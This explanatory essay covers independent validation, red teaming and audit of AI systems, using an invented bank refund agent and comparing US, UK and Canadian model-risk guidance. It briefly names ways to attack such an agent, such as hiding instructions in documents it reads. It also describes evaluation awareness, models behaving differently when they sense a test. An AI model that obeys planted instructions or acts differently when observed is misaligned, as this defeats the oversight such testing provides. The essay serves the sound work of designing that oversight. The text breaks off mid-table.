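# Independent Model Validation and Red-Team Findings as a Check on AI Deployment: The Second and Third Lines of Defence in Practice

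## What the three lines of defence are and which AI decisions they check

Organisations that build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems can ask people other than the builders to test a system, record its faults and press for repairs, both before and after release. Banks have an established practice of this kind called model validation, in which people who did not build a model review whether it works as claimed, where it fails and what its owners may use it for. AI developers also use red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The three lines of defence model is a common way to divide this work within an organisation and set who answers to whom.

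Independent review is needed because the people who know an AI system best also gain most from its release. Its builders know which data went into it, which tests it only just passed and what they left out for lack of time, but their bonuses, promotions and reputations tend to depend on shipping products. Even if nobody lies, an engineer who has worked on a product for a year will tend to read an ambiguous test result favourably, and a manager with a launch date will tend to agree. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a similar criticism made by Arndorfer and Minto in 2015, that the people who take risks have historically had an incentive to choose profit over caution when the two conflict. A reviewer from another department has less to gain from the release, but usually knows the system less well.

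### The model and its history

The first line is the people who build, own or run a system and answer for its risks. The second line is the risk, compliance and validation staff, who set standards for the first line and challenge its work. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines work and reports to the board of directors.

A widely known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. In the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), the first line owns risks, the second oversees them and the third gives independent assurance about them. The IIA argued that a third line is needed because the risk and compliance staff in the second cannot give a board a truly independent analysis of controls (measures that prevent, detect or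 limit harm, such as filters, access limits or approval steps). Those staff belong to management and may change the controls themselves. Internal auditors come closer to independence because they report to the board.

The model is older than that paper. Its origin is obscure, but Schuett places it in the late 1990s or early 2000s. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, suggested a similar approach in 1999, and the first explicit mention probably dates from 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when supervisors began to recommend it. But in 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded, according to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, that the model had failed partly because the boundaries between the lines had become unclear. Front-line staff, whose pay depended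 on revenue, also had higher status than the compliance, risk and audit staff who were supposed to restrain them.

In July 2020 the IIA revised the model and dropped "defense" from its name. The IIA (2020) reasoned in its announcement that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. In the revised text, the IIA explained that the lines are roles and need not match departments, that one team may hold roles in two lines, and that all the lines work at the same time despite their numbering. The first line remains responsible for managing risk however many people review its work. On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 text in its *Statements of Position* with a new statement written mainly for boards. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged.

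In the survey behind the IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 72% of some 3,200 internal audit and risk professionals said in late 2025 that their organisation uses the model to divide roles between the second and third lines. This figure may overstate how widely the model is used, because the IIA's own foundation ran the survey and the respondents work in the field. AI companies adopted the model late, if at all. In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that big technology companies or medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted it.

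There is little evidence on whether the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of it. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone, such as a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that auditors had not visited. The sample is small, and the perceived fall in risk may not be real. Critics add that the extra layers take time and money, that splitting responsibility for risk among several people may leave nobody effectively in charge, and that second-line staff may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett takes these as reasons to set the model up carefully, and thinks that how a company implements it probably matters more than the model itself. That seems right, but it means the case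 for the three lines at AI companies rests on plausible reasoning and experience in other industries.

### The lines at an AI company

In Schuett's proposal, the first line of defence starts with the person who runs an individual AI product at a big technology company, or the senior researcher who leads a project at a research laboratory. Responsibility then rises through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives, because each may come to rely on the other.

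Schuett assigns the second line to the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team. They supply expertise that engineers lack, write policies, train staff, track the number of incidents and identified risks, and challenge the first line. He says companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, which rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. But a technical safety team may hold much of the expertise needed to challenge the first line, and Schuett himself lists a lack of expertise among the second line's known weaknesses. A company that follows his advice would have to hire or train technical people for the risk team.

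The third line is an internal audit team under a chief audit executive, who reports to the board's audit committee. Most members of that committee are non-executive directors, who work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who does not answer to those executives. Schuett suggests that an ethics board could share the work if it is independent of management.

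### An invented example: a bank's customer-service agent

To illustrate these roles, suppose a bank offers its customers an agent, a chat program that can take actions as well as answer questions. The bank bought the agent's language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own) from an outside developer. The agent can issue refunds and handles 50,000 conversations a day, so a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand affects 50 a day, or about 1,500 a month.

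The bank's first line is the engineers who connected the language model to the refund system, the operations staff who watch the agent daily, and the head of customer-service products, who owns it. Its second line is the compliance department and, under the chief risk officer, a validation team and a red team. Its third line is internal audit, whose head reports to the audit committee.

The language model's developer is outside all three lines. Its test results are useful evidence for the bank, but it tested a general-purpose model and does not know this bank's refund rules. It also sells the model, so it has an interest in favourable results.

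### Validation, red teaming and audit

Validators check whether the system works as claimed. If the product team claims that the agent decides 98% of refund requests correctly, the validators test that figure on conversations the product team did not pick, and look for the kinds of request where the agent does worse.

Red teamers ask how someone could make the system fail. They might pose as a bank employee, invent a receipt, or hide an instruction in a document that the agent will read. An agent can do well with the validators and badly with the red team, because the 98% applies to ordinary customers. A fraudster who finds one phrase that gets a refund will use it repeatedly and probably share it.

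Auditors ask whether the checking process works. They might sample the findings, which are recorded defects that each have a severity grade and a named owner, and look for evidence that somebody fixed each one. They might also check that the people who approved a release had the authority to do so.

The second and third lines use some of the same methods, but for different purposes. Schuett suggests that the third line could engage its own red team, before or after release, to see whether the first two lines had found all the relevant risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits at three levels: the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, and the governance that authorises its use. Some of the model-level work closely resembles validation, such as checking whether tests for dangerous capabilities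 reflect the model's real behaviour. A validator measures the agent's error rate to learn about the agent, while an auditor might repeat part of the measurement to check whether the validators did it properly.

### Why a team's name does not settle its line

A team called "red team" or "AI assurance" could belong to any of the three lines, depending on whom it reports to and what it decides.

Suppose the bank's red team reported to the head of customer-service products. The person who most wants to launch the agent would then set the team's budget, write its members' performance reviews and decide which of its findings to pass on. That would make the team part of the first line. It would still be useful for catching defects early and cheaply, but the bank could not count its work as an independent check. Effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence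 and standing to get things changed, would have to come from somewhere else.

Which line a team belongs to depends as much on what it decides as on whom it reports to. In Schuett's example, a legal team that only writes opinions for the product managers is in the second line, but one that is responsible for ensuring compliance can be part of the first. By the same logic, a validator at the bank who chooses the agent's refund limit has made a first-line decision, and somebody else should review it.

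Internal auditors can drift in this way too. The IIA holds that they should not give assurance on activities they are, or recently were, responsible for, and that a qualified third party should do so instead. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents said their head of internal audit oversaw or held some second-line function.

The 2026 statement gives the second line the job of providing "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, objects that half the company now fits this description. Information security staff, for example, both operate controls and advise other people on theirs. He has a point about departments, but the distinction between the first and second lines still works for single tasks. A security engineer at the bank who runs the agent's access limits is doing first-line work, and a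 colleague who reviews those limits without having set them is doing second-line work, even if they share an office. Independence within the second line remains a matter of degree, because its members are part of management regardless of the organisation chart.

### The decisions that reviewers can check

An organisation makes a series of decisions when it releases an AI system. It can place a release gate at each one, a point at which the system may not proceed until named people have approved it.

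| Decision | What the organisation must settle | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to train or adapt a model, on which data and with which safeguards | The developer has already trained the model. The bank decides whether to buy it and whether to adapt it using past conversations |
| Internal use | Whether staff may use the system before any customer does | Employees try the agent on dummy accounts |
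| Limited release | Which users get it first, how many, and what the system may do for them | The agent takes 1,000 conversations a day |
| General release | Whether to open it to everyone | The agent takes all 50,000 |
| Later changes | Which changes need fresh checks | The developer replaces the language model, or the bank raises the refund limit |

The bank risks little when its employees try the agent on dummy accounts, but internal use is much riskier for a developer of the most capable models. Gomez and colleagues point to misuse by insiders, theft of the model and harmful actions by autonomous systems, all of which can happen before any public release. They note that outside assurance still largely leaves this period out. A company that waits until just before launch to check its systems will also miss it.

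A limited release provides some evidence about how a general release will go, but it can miss rare faults. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would occur about five times a day at full volume. In a two-week trial at 1,000 conversations a day, the chance that none of the 14,000 conversations contains the fault is (1 − 1/10,000)^14,000, or about 25%. Two weeks without a fault is therefore weak evidence that no such fault exists. Reviewers can ask for a longer trial or have the red team look for rare faults deliberately.

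Later changes are the easiest of these decisions to overlook, because nobody holds a launch meeting for them. They can also be frequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so a bank that adopted each new one would replace the core of its agent about three times a year. The engineers will usually hear of a change first and have an incentive to call it minor, so it makes sense for the second line to write the rule on which changes count as major, and to do so before the first change arrives.

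## How to make reviewers independent enough to challenge the builders

The second line can write a rule on which changes need new checks, but the rule is of little use if engineers can ignore the people who apply it. US bank supervisors have issued guidance on validating models since at least 2000, and in 2011 they made "effective challenge" the guidance's guiding principle.

### What effective challenge requires

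The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main US bank supervisors, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) in 2011. Under this guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have good incentives when they gain nothing from an approval. The supervisors thought that it would help to have separation between reviewers and developers, sensible pay, and a culture that lets people question decisions. Competent reviewers have technical skill and know the business. A validator who understands language models but has never read the bank's refund rules cannot tell a correct refund from a wrong one. Reviewers get influence from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. The supervisors suggested checking for influence by looking for models that the bank changed, or used differently,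 because of the reviewers' work.

The supervisors also explained why a bank cannot leave this job to the managers who use a model. They know the business but tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and they seldom complain about an error in their favour. At the invented bank, rising complaints would soon alert the head of customer-service products if the agent refused valid refunds. The same manager might take much longer to question an agent that paid out too readily, because customers would be pleased.

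On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says effective challenge requires people with appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about changes. Expertise and standing are close to what the 2011 text called competence and influence. Independence replaces incentives, but it is not a full substitute, because a validator in a separate department can still earn a bonus for launches. The agencies mention that development and validation groups may have misaligned incentives, but they left out the earlier advice to tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They also left out the statement that validators should have explicit authority to take their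 findings to higher levels.

### Who has to follow the guidance

The US banking agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for non-compliance. They can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. Davis Polk, a law firm, calls this a deliberate departure from the past, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law.

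The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. They exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The invented bank's agent is both generative and agentic, so the guidance doesn't cover it, whatever the bank's size. The bank would have to choose its controls under its general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

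British and Canadian supervisors cover more AI systems, but the new Canadian guideline has not yet taken effect.

| | United States: SR 26-2 | United Kingdom: SS1/23 | Canada: revised E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and some investment firms with approval to calculate regulatory capital using their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions |
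| Status | Guidance, with no criticism for non-compliance | Supervisory expectations, with a self-assessment at least once a year | Supervisory expectations, scaled to risk |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Included if it meets the definition of a model | Included |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies its principles to models "regardless of technology", according to the summary page for *SS1/23* (2023). The full text, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), defines a model broadly enough to include one with qualitative output, so a language model that answers customers would seem to qualify. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments, clarified on 23 April that a firm does not have to meet these expectations to get a capital model approved. It has 12 months to comply after its first approval.

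Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its new *Guideline E-23* (2025) on 11 September 2025. It explicitly covers AI and machine learning and calls for a review process that is independent of model development. Firms had asked whether expectations differ for generative AI. Munipalle replied for OSFI, in the letter published with the guideline, that the principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. Austin and Ariganello (2026) explain in *Client Advisory* that the 2017 edition remains in place until May 2027. That edition applies only to deposit-taking institutions.

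An AI developer that is not a bank doesn't have to follow these texts, but it can borrow from them because they describe how to set up a review team in more detail than most companies would work out for themselves.

### Reporting line and pay

A validation team could report to the head of the product, to the chief risk officer, or to the chief risk officer while also having direct access to a board committee. The further the team sits from the product, the more independent it is, but the later it hears about problems.

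Where few people understand a system, its builders can run the tests and have an independent party review the results. The PRA accepts independent review of test results as one way to secure impartiality. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC allowed builders to do some of the validation but insisted that the independent party do extra work of its own. A reviewer who only reads the builders' tests will probably miss whatever the builders did not think to test.

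A reporting line has failed if findings become milder between the draft and the final report without new evidence. An organisation can check this easily if it keeps the drafts.

Even with a good reporting line, validators can lose their independence because of how they are paid. The simplest arrangement puts them in the same bonus scheme as everyone else, which gives them a financial interest in the launch. The PRA suggests separate incentives for validators and developers, while the 2011 US text recommended rewarding the quality of validations and the degree of critical, unbiased review. But quality is hard to measure. A bonus for each finding would encourage trivial findings, and a bonus for finishing on time would encourage approvals. Experienced reviewers could re-examine a sample of each validator's work every year, but they are expensive and may be scarce.

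Promotion is harder to fix than pay. If a validator's best next job is on the product team, the validator has a reason to stay on good terms with that team. A senior career path within validation would help, but people who never build anything may lose touch with how systems work. It is a bad sign if the validators who press hardest keep leaving while their more agreeable colleagues move to product jobs.

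### Budget and access

If the product team pays for each review, it can ask for a smaller one. A developer that hires an outside assessor can do the same. A central budget under the chief risk officer prevents this, but reviews then seem free to the product teams and a queue may form. The organisation could instead set the budget by a formula based on the number and riskiness of its systems. Under its new guideline, Canada's OSFI wants institutions to be able to show that they have the structure and resources for sound model governance. The funding arrangement is failing if the number of systems grows but the validation team does not, so that each review covers less.

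More money may not help quickly. In late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that second-line caution may delay AI projects, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). A shortage of AI skills was one possible cause. The people who can test a language model are often the people the product team wants to hire, so a validation team that pays less will tend to lose them.

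Validators' access ranges from a file that the builders prepare to a standing right to read the code, data and logs and to interview staff. Wider access takes up the engineers' time and exposes customers' private conversations to more people. A bank can limit the privacy risk by removing names from the conversations and recording who reads them. The PRA holds a model's owner accountable for giving validators all the information they need. Validators lack proper access if their report contains only evidence that the builders chose to supply.

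Challenging the builders is harder when they work for an outside vendor. The US agencies acknowledge that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still regard validation of vendor products as important. OSFI declined to make an exception for vendors that refuse to share documents, so each institution must obtain what it needs. The invented bank will have the most leverage before it signs the contract, and should settle the validators' access then. If the vendor still refuses, the validators can test the agent on their own cases, but they will know less about why it fails.

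### Time before release and the power to block

Suppose the bank has three validators, each of whom can check 70 of the agent's conversations a day. The product team hands over the agent two working days before launch, so the validators can check 420 conversations, or 42 for each of ten kinds of refund request. If the agent mishandles one kind of request 5% of the time, the chance that none of those 42 conversations contains the error is 0.95^42, or about 12%. With five days, the validators could check 105 of each kind, and the chance would fall below 1%.

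The bank could write a minimum review period into its policy, with more time for riskier systems, and begin the period only when the validators have everything they asked for. This delays some launches that would have gone well. Validators could also join during development, which saves time at the end, but they may start to offer design advice and later have to judge a system they helped design.

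Some use of a model before validation is complete is defensible. SR 26-2 allows it for urgent business needs, provided that the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. OSFI likewise lets institutions write an exceptions policy for limited and specific uses. But if most launches go through the exception, the organisation no longer has a minimum review period in practice.

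Reviewers' powers over a release range from advice to a veto. In between, a reviewer can recommend a decision to a separate approver, as under OSFI's approach, or impose conditions such as a lower refund limit. OSFI lets the approver accept a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating controls or the people responsible for the model justify its use. The 2011 US text was stricter about significant deficiencies. Until a bank had resolved them, it was supposed to avoid using the model or use it only under very tight constraints.

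A veto gives reviewers the most influence, but it also makes them partly responsible for the launch. They may block too much, because people will blame them for a bad release but rarely for blocking a good one. Managers will also put more pressure on them. Having reviewers make a recommendation to a separate approver reduces these problems, although the approver can overrule sound findings. This seems the better choice for most systems, provided that reviewers can appeal to someone above the approver. If approvers repeatedly overrule reviewers without giving reasons, the reviewers can only advise in practice, even if the policy gives them more power.

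### Whether formal separation is necessary

In SR 26-2, the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, describes this as a notable shift that gives less weight to independence. It suggests banks may want to revisit policies requiring structural independence.

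In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that independence is not an end in itself and should be "judged by actions and outcomes". The newer text keeps this idea. The main change is that the agencies removed material around it, especially the detail on reporting lines, pay and authority.

There is a good case for putting rigour first, because separate departments can produce worthless reviews if the reviewers do not understand the system or nobody listens to them. A small bank may have only two people who understand its models, and putting them in different departments could leave it with one weak builder and one weak reviewer. Formal requirements also take effort that could go into testing. Orrick reports industry complaints that supervisors applied the 2011 guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially at small banks.

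One reason to formally separate reviewers from builders is that rigour is hard to observe. A director can quickly find out who sets the validators' bonuses, but would need an expert to repeat part of their review to judge its rigour, probably after the launch. Conflicts of interest also do little visible harm while results are good. Reviewers who report to the product head may do excellent work for years, then give way on the one finding that would cancel an important release. An organisation cannot easily create an independent team at short notice. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority described firms that had started using AI tools before deciding who would govern them. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, those firms had no clear route for escalating problems or challenging decisions when risks emerged.

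The agencies are right that rigour matters most, but that is not a good reason to stop separating reviewers from builders. Separation costs a large bank or AI developer fairly little compared with a bad release. A small organisation can reasonably keep one team and bring in an outsider to review its riskiest systems. Both should have someone check the quality of the reviews, because separation alone does not guarantee it.

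### Evidence from banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at about 70 large US bank holding companies. Among other things, the index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during it, meaning roughly that their shares lost less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

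Several parts of the index measure pay and seniority, so these results support giving risk staff high standing as much as making them independent. But the study is observational. Although it controlled for other differences between banks, a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, which would make the officer's effect look larger than it is.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' estimates of their trading risk with their actual losses at fewer than 20 large banks in 2002–2012. Each bank used its own models to estimate a daily trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold, so banks short of capital had a reason to report one. After a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its estimate significantly more often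 in the following quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

This is good evidence that people understate risk when they gain from a low estimate, though the sample is small and the motive was inferred from the pattern of losses. It is weaker evidence about the remedy, because the study did not compare banks with strong and weak validation teams. The under-reporting also happened even though bank rules required firms to compare their estimates with their losses.

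The two bank studies make it more plausible that independent, senior reviewers would help at an AI developer, but they cannot show how much. A trading desk learns every day whether it lost more than its model predicted, while a developer that underestimates the chance of a rare and serious misuse may not find out until the misuse happens. Banks also had supervisors who could raise their capital requirements, whereas much of the checking at AI developers is voluntary. Share prices and bad loans measure losses to the bank, but much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people outside the company.

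### A test for the bank agent's validators

The following questions test independence by asking what people can do and have done. The answers describe the invented bank.

| Question | The bank's answer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who could punish the validators for an unwelcome finding? | The chief risk officer sets their pay and budget, but a fifth of their bonus depends on launches across the bank | Fail |
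| Do they know the technology and the business? | Two have tested language models, and the third handled refund disputes for six years | Pass |
| Who chose the evidence? | They picked their own conversations from the bank's logs. The vendor refused to share its test data | Partial pass |
| What changed because of their last ten reviews? | The bank altered three models and restricted the use of a fourth | Pass |
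| Can they go over the product head's view? | They have an escalation right, which lets them take an unresolved finding to a higher authority without the builders' consent. It stops at the chief risk officer | Partial pass |

The bank should remove the launch target from the validators' bonus before the review starts, which would cost it almost nothing. It should also let them take a serious finding to the board's risk committee, in case the chief risk officer has already promised a launch date. If the bank never gets the vendor's test data, the validators should state in their report what they could not examine, and the bank could keep the agent's refund limit low until it has seen from its own records how the agent behaves.

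## How to validate an AI system before release

Once a bank's validators are independent, they need a procedure. SR 26-2, the guidance from the Federal Reserve and other US agencies, excludes generative AI but still gives validators a workable outline. It divides validation into three components. Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design and the evidence behind it, outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

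The agencies had in mind models that produce numbers, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The invented bank's agent holds conversations and pays out money, so its validators must first decide what to measure.

### Listing the system and setting the depth of review

Validators can only review systems they know about, so the first step is to enter the agent in an inventory, a record of every model in use or under development. A useful entry would list the agent's owner, the version of its language model, the instructions the bank wrote for it, the documents it can read and the actions it can take. The version matters because a test result for one version may not hold for the next. An inventory also shows where systems share a weakness. If the bank also uses the agent's language model to draft loan letters, one fault could affect both systems.

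The next step is to decide how deep the review should go. Under the US guidance, this depends largely on materiality, which combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions rely on the model) with purpose (what the bank uses it for). For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes. A chat program that only gives out branch opening hours could use the same language model as the refund agent and still need far less review. The refund agent should get a full review because it moves customers' money on a large scale. The second line should set the materiality rating, because a low rating would save the agent's owner time.

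### Fixing the claims and pass marks in advance

Before anyone runs a test, the validators should write down what the product team claims and which results would count as failure. If they wait until they see the results, they may decide that a score such as 96% is good enough.

Suppose the bank's plan has three pass marks. The agent must decide at least 98% of all refund requests correctly, and at least 95% within each of the ten kinds of request. The validators must also be able to say with 95% confidence that no more than one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful output. The plan defines a harmful output as one that reveals another customer's data or pays a refund of more than $50 against the rules. Without a definition, the two sides would argue about each case after seeing it.

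The plan also has to set the number of conversations. With 42 of each kind, two errors would be an error rate just under 5%, which looks like a pass, but an agent that gets 14% of those requests wrong would make two or fewer errors about one time in 20.

### Examining the design

The validators can judge whether the agent's design is sound by following a refund request from the customer's first message to the payment. They should check where the bank enforces its refund limit. If the limit exists only in the language model's instructions, a customer may persuade the agent to exceed it. If the payment software rejects any refund over $50, the limit holds regardless of what the model writes.

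Nobody can inspect a language model's reasoning the way a validator can check the formula in a credit model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that studying a model's theory may be impractical, and suggest interpretability measures (ways to work out what drives a model's outputs) or comparison with other models. Many interpretability methods need access to the model's internals, which the bank's vendor keeps hidden. The bank could still give the same requests to a competing model and to its own staff, then examine the cases where the answers differ.

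The agencies expect a bank to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and to document any adjustments it makes. Suppose the validators find that the agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers who write in Spanish. Without the vendor's training data, they cannot tell whether Portuguese speakers will have the same problem. They should approve only the uses they have tested, and the contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

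### Reproducing the builders' tests and running new ones

The validators should next repeat the product team's own tests, which takes little effort and is often informative. Suppose the team reported 98% on a set of 1,000 requests, but the validators get 94% on the same set. The team had dropped 40 requests on which the agent timed out, and the agent got 940 of the remaining 960 right. The validators counted the timeouts as failures because a customer whose request times out does not get a refund.

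Validators also need new tests, because reproducing a test doesn't show whether it was a good one. Four problems can make the test results misleading.

The model may have seen the test data in training, in which case it can repeat the right answer without being able to handle a similar case. Last year's conversations are a poor test if the bank used them to adapt the agent. The validators could test the agent on conversations from after the training period, which the agencies call out-of-time testing, and write some new cases themselves. A much lower score on the new cases suggests that the old score was inflated. The validators should also hide some cases from the builders, who would otherwise fix those cases and leave similar ones broken.

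Weak elicitation means the testers did not try hard enough to draw out what the system can do. This matters most when someone claims that a system cannot do something harmful. A single plain request may fail where a better-worded request, extra tools or repeated attempts would succeed. If each attempt to trick the agent into issuing a refund works one time in 1,000, a fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Validators who try each trick once will probably report that none works.

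Some models also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The August *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists it among the limitations and warns that it may be more common than the company believes. A customer called "Test User 7" with an account opened that morning is an obvious clue. The bank can make its tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use by basing them on real conversations with the names changed. It can also compare the test results with the agent's behaviour during the limited release. If the agent does clearly worse with real customers, the validators should trust the live results.

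Finally, testers often have a second language model grade the conversations, because reading thousands of them takes people a long time, and this grader can be wrong. The bank can measure the grader's errors by giving it 200 conversations that staff have already judged harmful. If it flags 120 of them, it misses 40%. The validators also need to know how often it flags harmless conversations, because harmful ones are rare. In 10,000 conversations of which ten are harmful, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones produces about 100 false alarms. People then have to read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest.

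### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose the validators run 300 independent test conversations and find no harmful output. If each conversation has a chance *p* of containing a harmful output, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the validators look for the *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

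(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so 300*p* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. (The exact answer is 0.99%.) For any reasonably large number *n* of clean conversations, the same steps give an upper bound of 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

At 50,000 conversations a day, a rate of 1% would mean 500 harmful ones, though the true number could be zero. If the rate were above 1%, the validators would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the test. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what they had reason to believe before the test.

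The bank's three validators can check 210 conversations a day between them, so lower bounds soon become expensive.

| Clean conversations | Upper bound on the harmful rate | Harmful conversations a day at that rate | Working days for three validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 14 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 143 |

The bank therefore needs about 3,000 clean conversations to show that the system meets its pass mark of one in 1,000. For much rarer harms, it probably makes more sense to limit the damage than to keep adding tests. The bank could, for example, delay large refunds until an employee has looked at them.

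The rule also depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

- **The conversations must be independent.** If the validators wrote 30 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and the fault depends on the scenario, they have something closer to 30 tests than 300. The bound rises to about 10%.
- **They must resemble real use.** Tests built from ordinary customers' requests give no bound for fraudsters, who choose their words to cause a failure.
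- **The grader must catch every harmful output.** If it catches 60%, the bound becomes 3/(300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%, which is more than 800 conversations a day.
- **The system must stay the same.** A new language model or a new set of instructions needs a new test.
- **The validators must not pick the best of several runs.** Suppose the builders submit 20 versions, each with a true harmful rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of a clean run, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

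A similar mistake occurs when the validators find one harmful output, the engineers repair it and they rerun the same 300 conversations. The second run is clean partly because the engineers knew which conversations were in the test, so the repaired agent needs to be tested on new ones. If the bank doesn't repair the agent, one failure in 300 conversations gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on its failure rate.

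### Comparing results with real outcomes

Validators of a credit model can check its predictions against which borrowers later default. For an AI agent that decides refund requests, the nearest equivalent is what happens after each decision, such as a successful complaint or the discovery of fraud. Before release, validators can run the agent on old requests that staff have settled and compare its decisions with the final results. But the customers in those records were replying to an employee and might have answered the agent differently. A limited release partly fills this gap by showing how customers respond to the agent.

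Customers will rarely complain about refunds that the agent should have refused, so staff should decide a random sample of requests again without seeing the agent's decisions. If they disagree with 4 of 200 refusals and 14 of 200 approvals, the agent's error rates are 2% for refusals and 7% for approvals.

### Stating the limits and planning the monitoring

The validators should state in their report what the agent may be used for as well as whether it passed. For example, they might approve one version of the agent for refunds of up to $50 requested in English, but not for fraud claims. The US agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and advise further analysis before a bank extends its use. A written limit makes it easy to tell when the bank has extended the agent's use.

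The monitoring plan should name the measures, the level that requires action and the person who must act. The bank could have staff check a random sample of conversations every day and lower the refund limit if errors exceed a set level. It should check more often after changing its fees or refund rules, because the agent may keep applying the old ones. SR 26-2 suggests regularly reassessing a model's known limitations. For example, if the validators could not test the agent in Spanish before release, the bank should count how many customers write in Spanish afterwards.

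### Validating a written safety argument

Counting failures works for harms common enough to appear in a test. AI developers also have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. They can't measure a rate for these, so they write an argument that the risk is low, and a reviewer checks whether the evidence supports it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered the risk that the company's models could automate research and development and rapidly accelerate progress in technical fields. The company feared that this could upset the balance of power within and between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the AI systems had dangerous goals. It rated the risk as very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to fully automate the necessary work.

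METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that argument and published its assessment in May 2026. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the main claims one at a time, considering whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. Because METR treated these as separate questions, it could agree with a claim even if it found Anthropic's argument for it inadequate.

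Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 already scored too well on most of the company's tests of autonomy for them to be informative. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR found these faults:

| Fault | METR's grade | What METR recommended or expected |
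|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so the survey could not show that the chance was very low | Significant | Offer an answer such as "<1%", or let people give any percentage |
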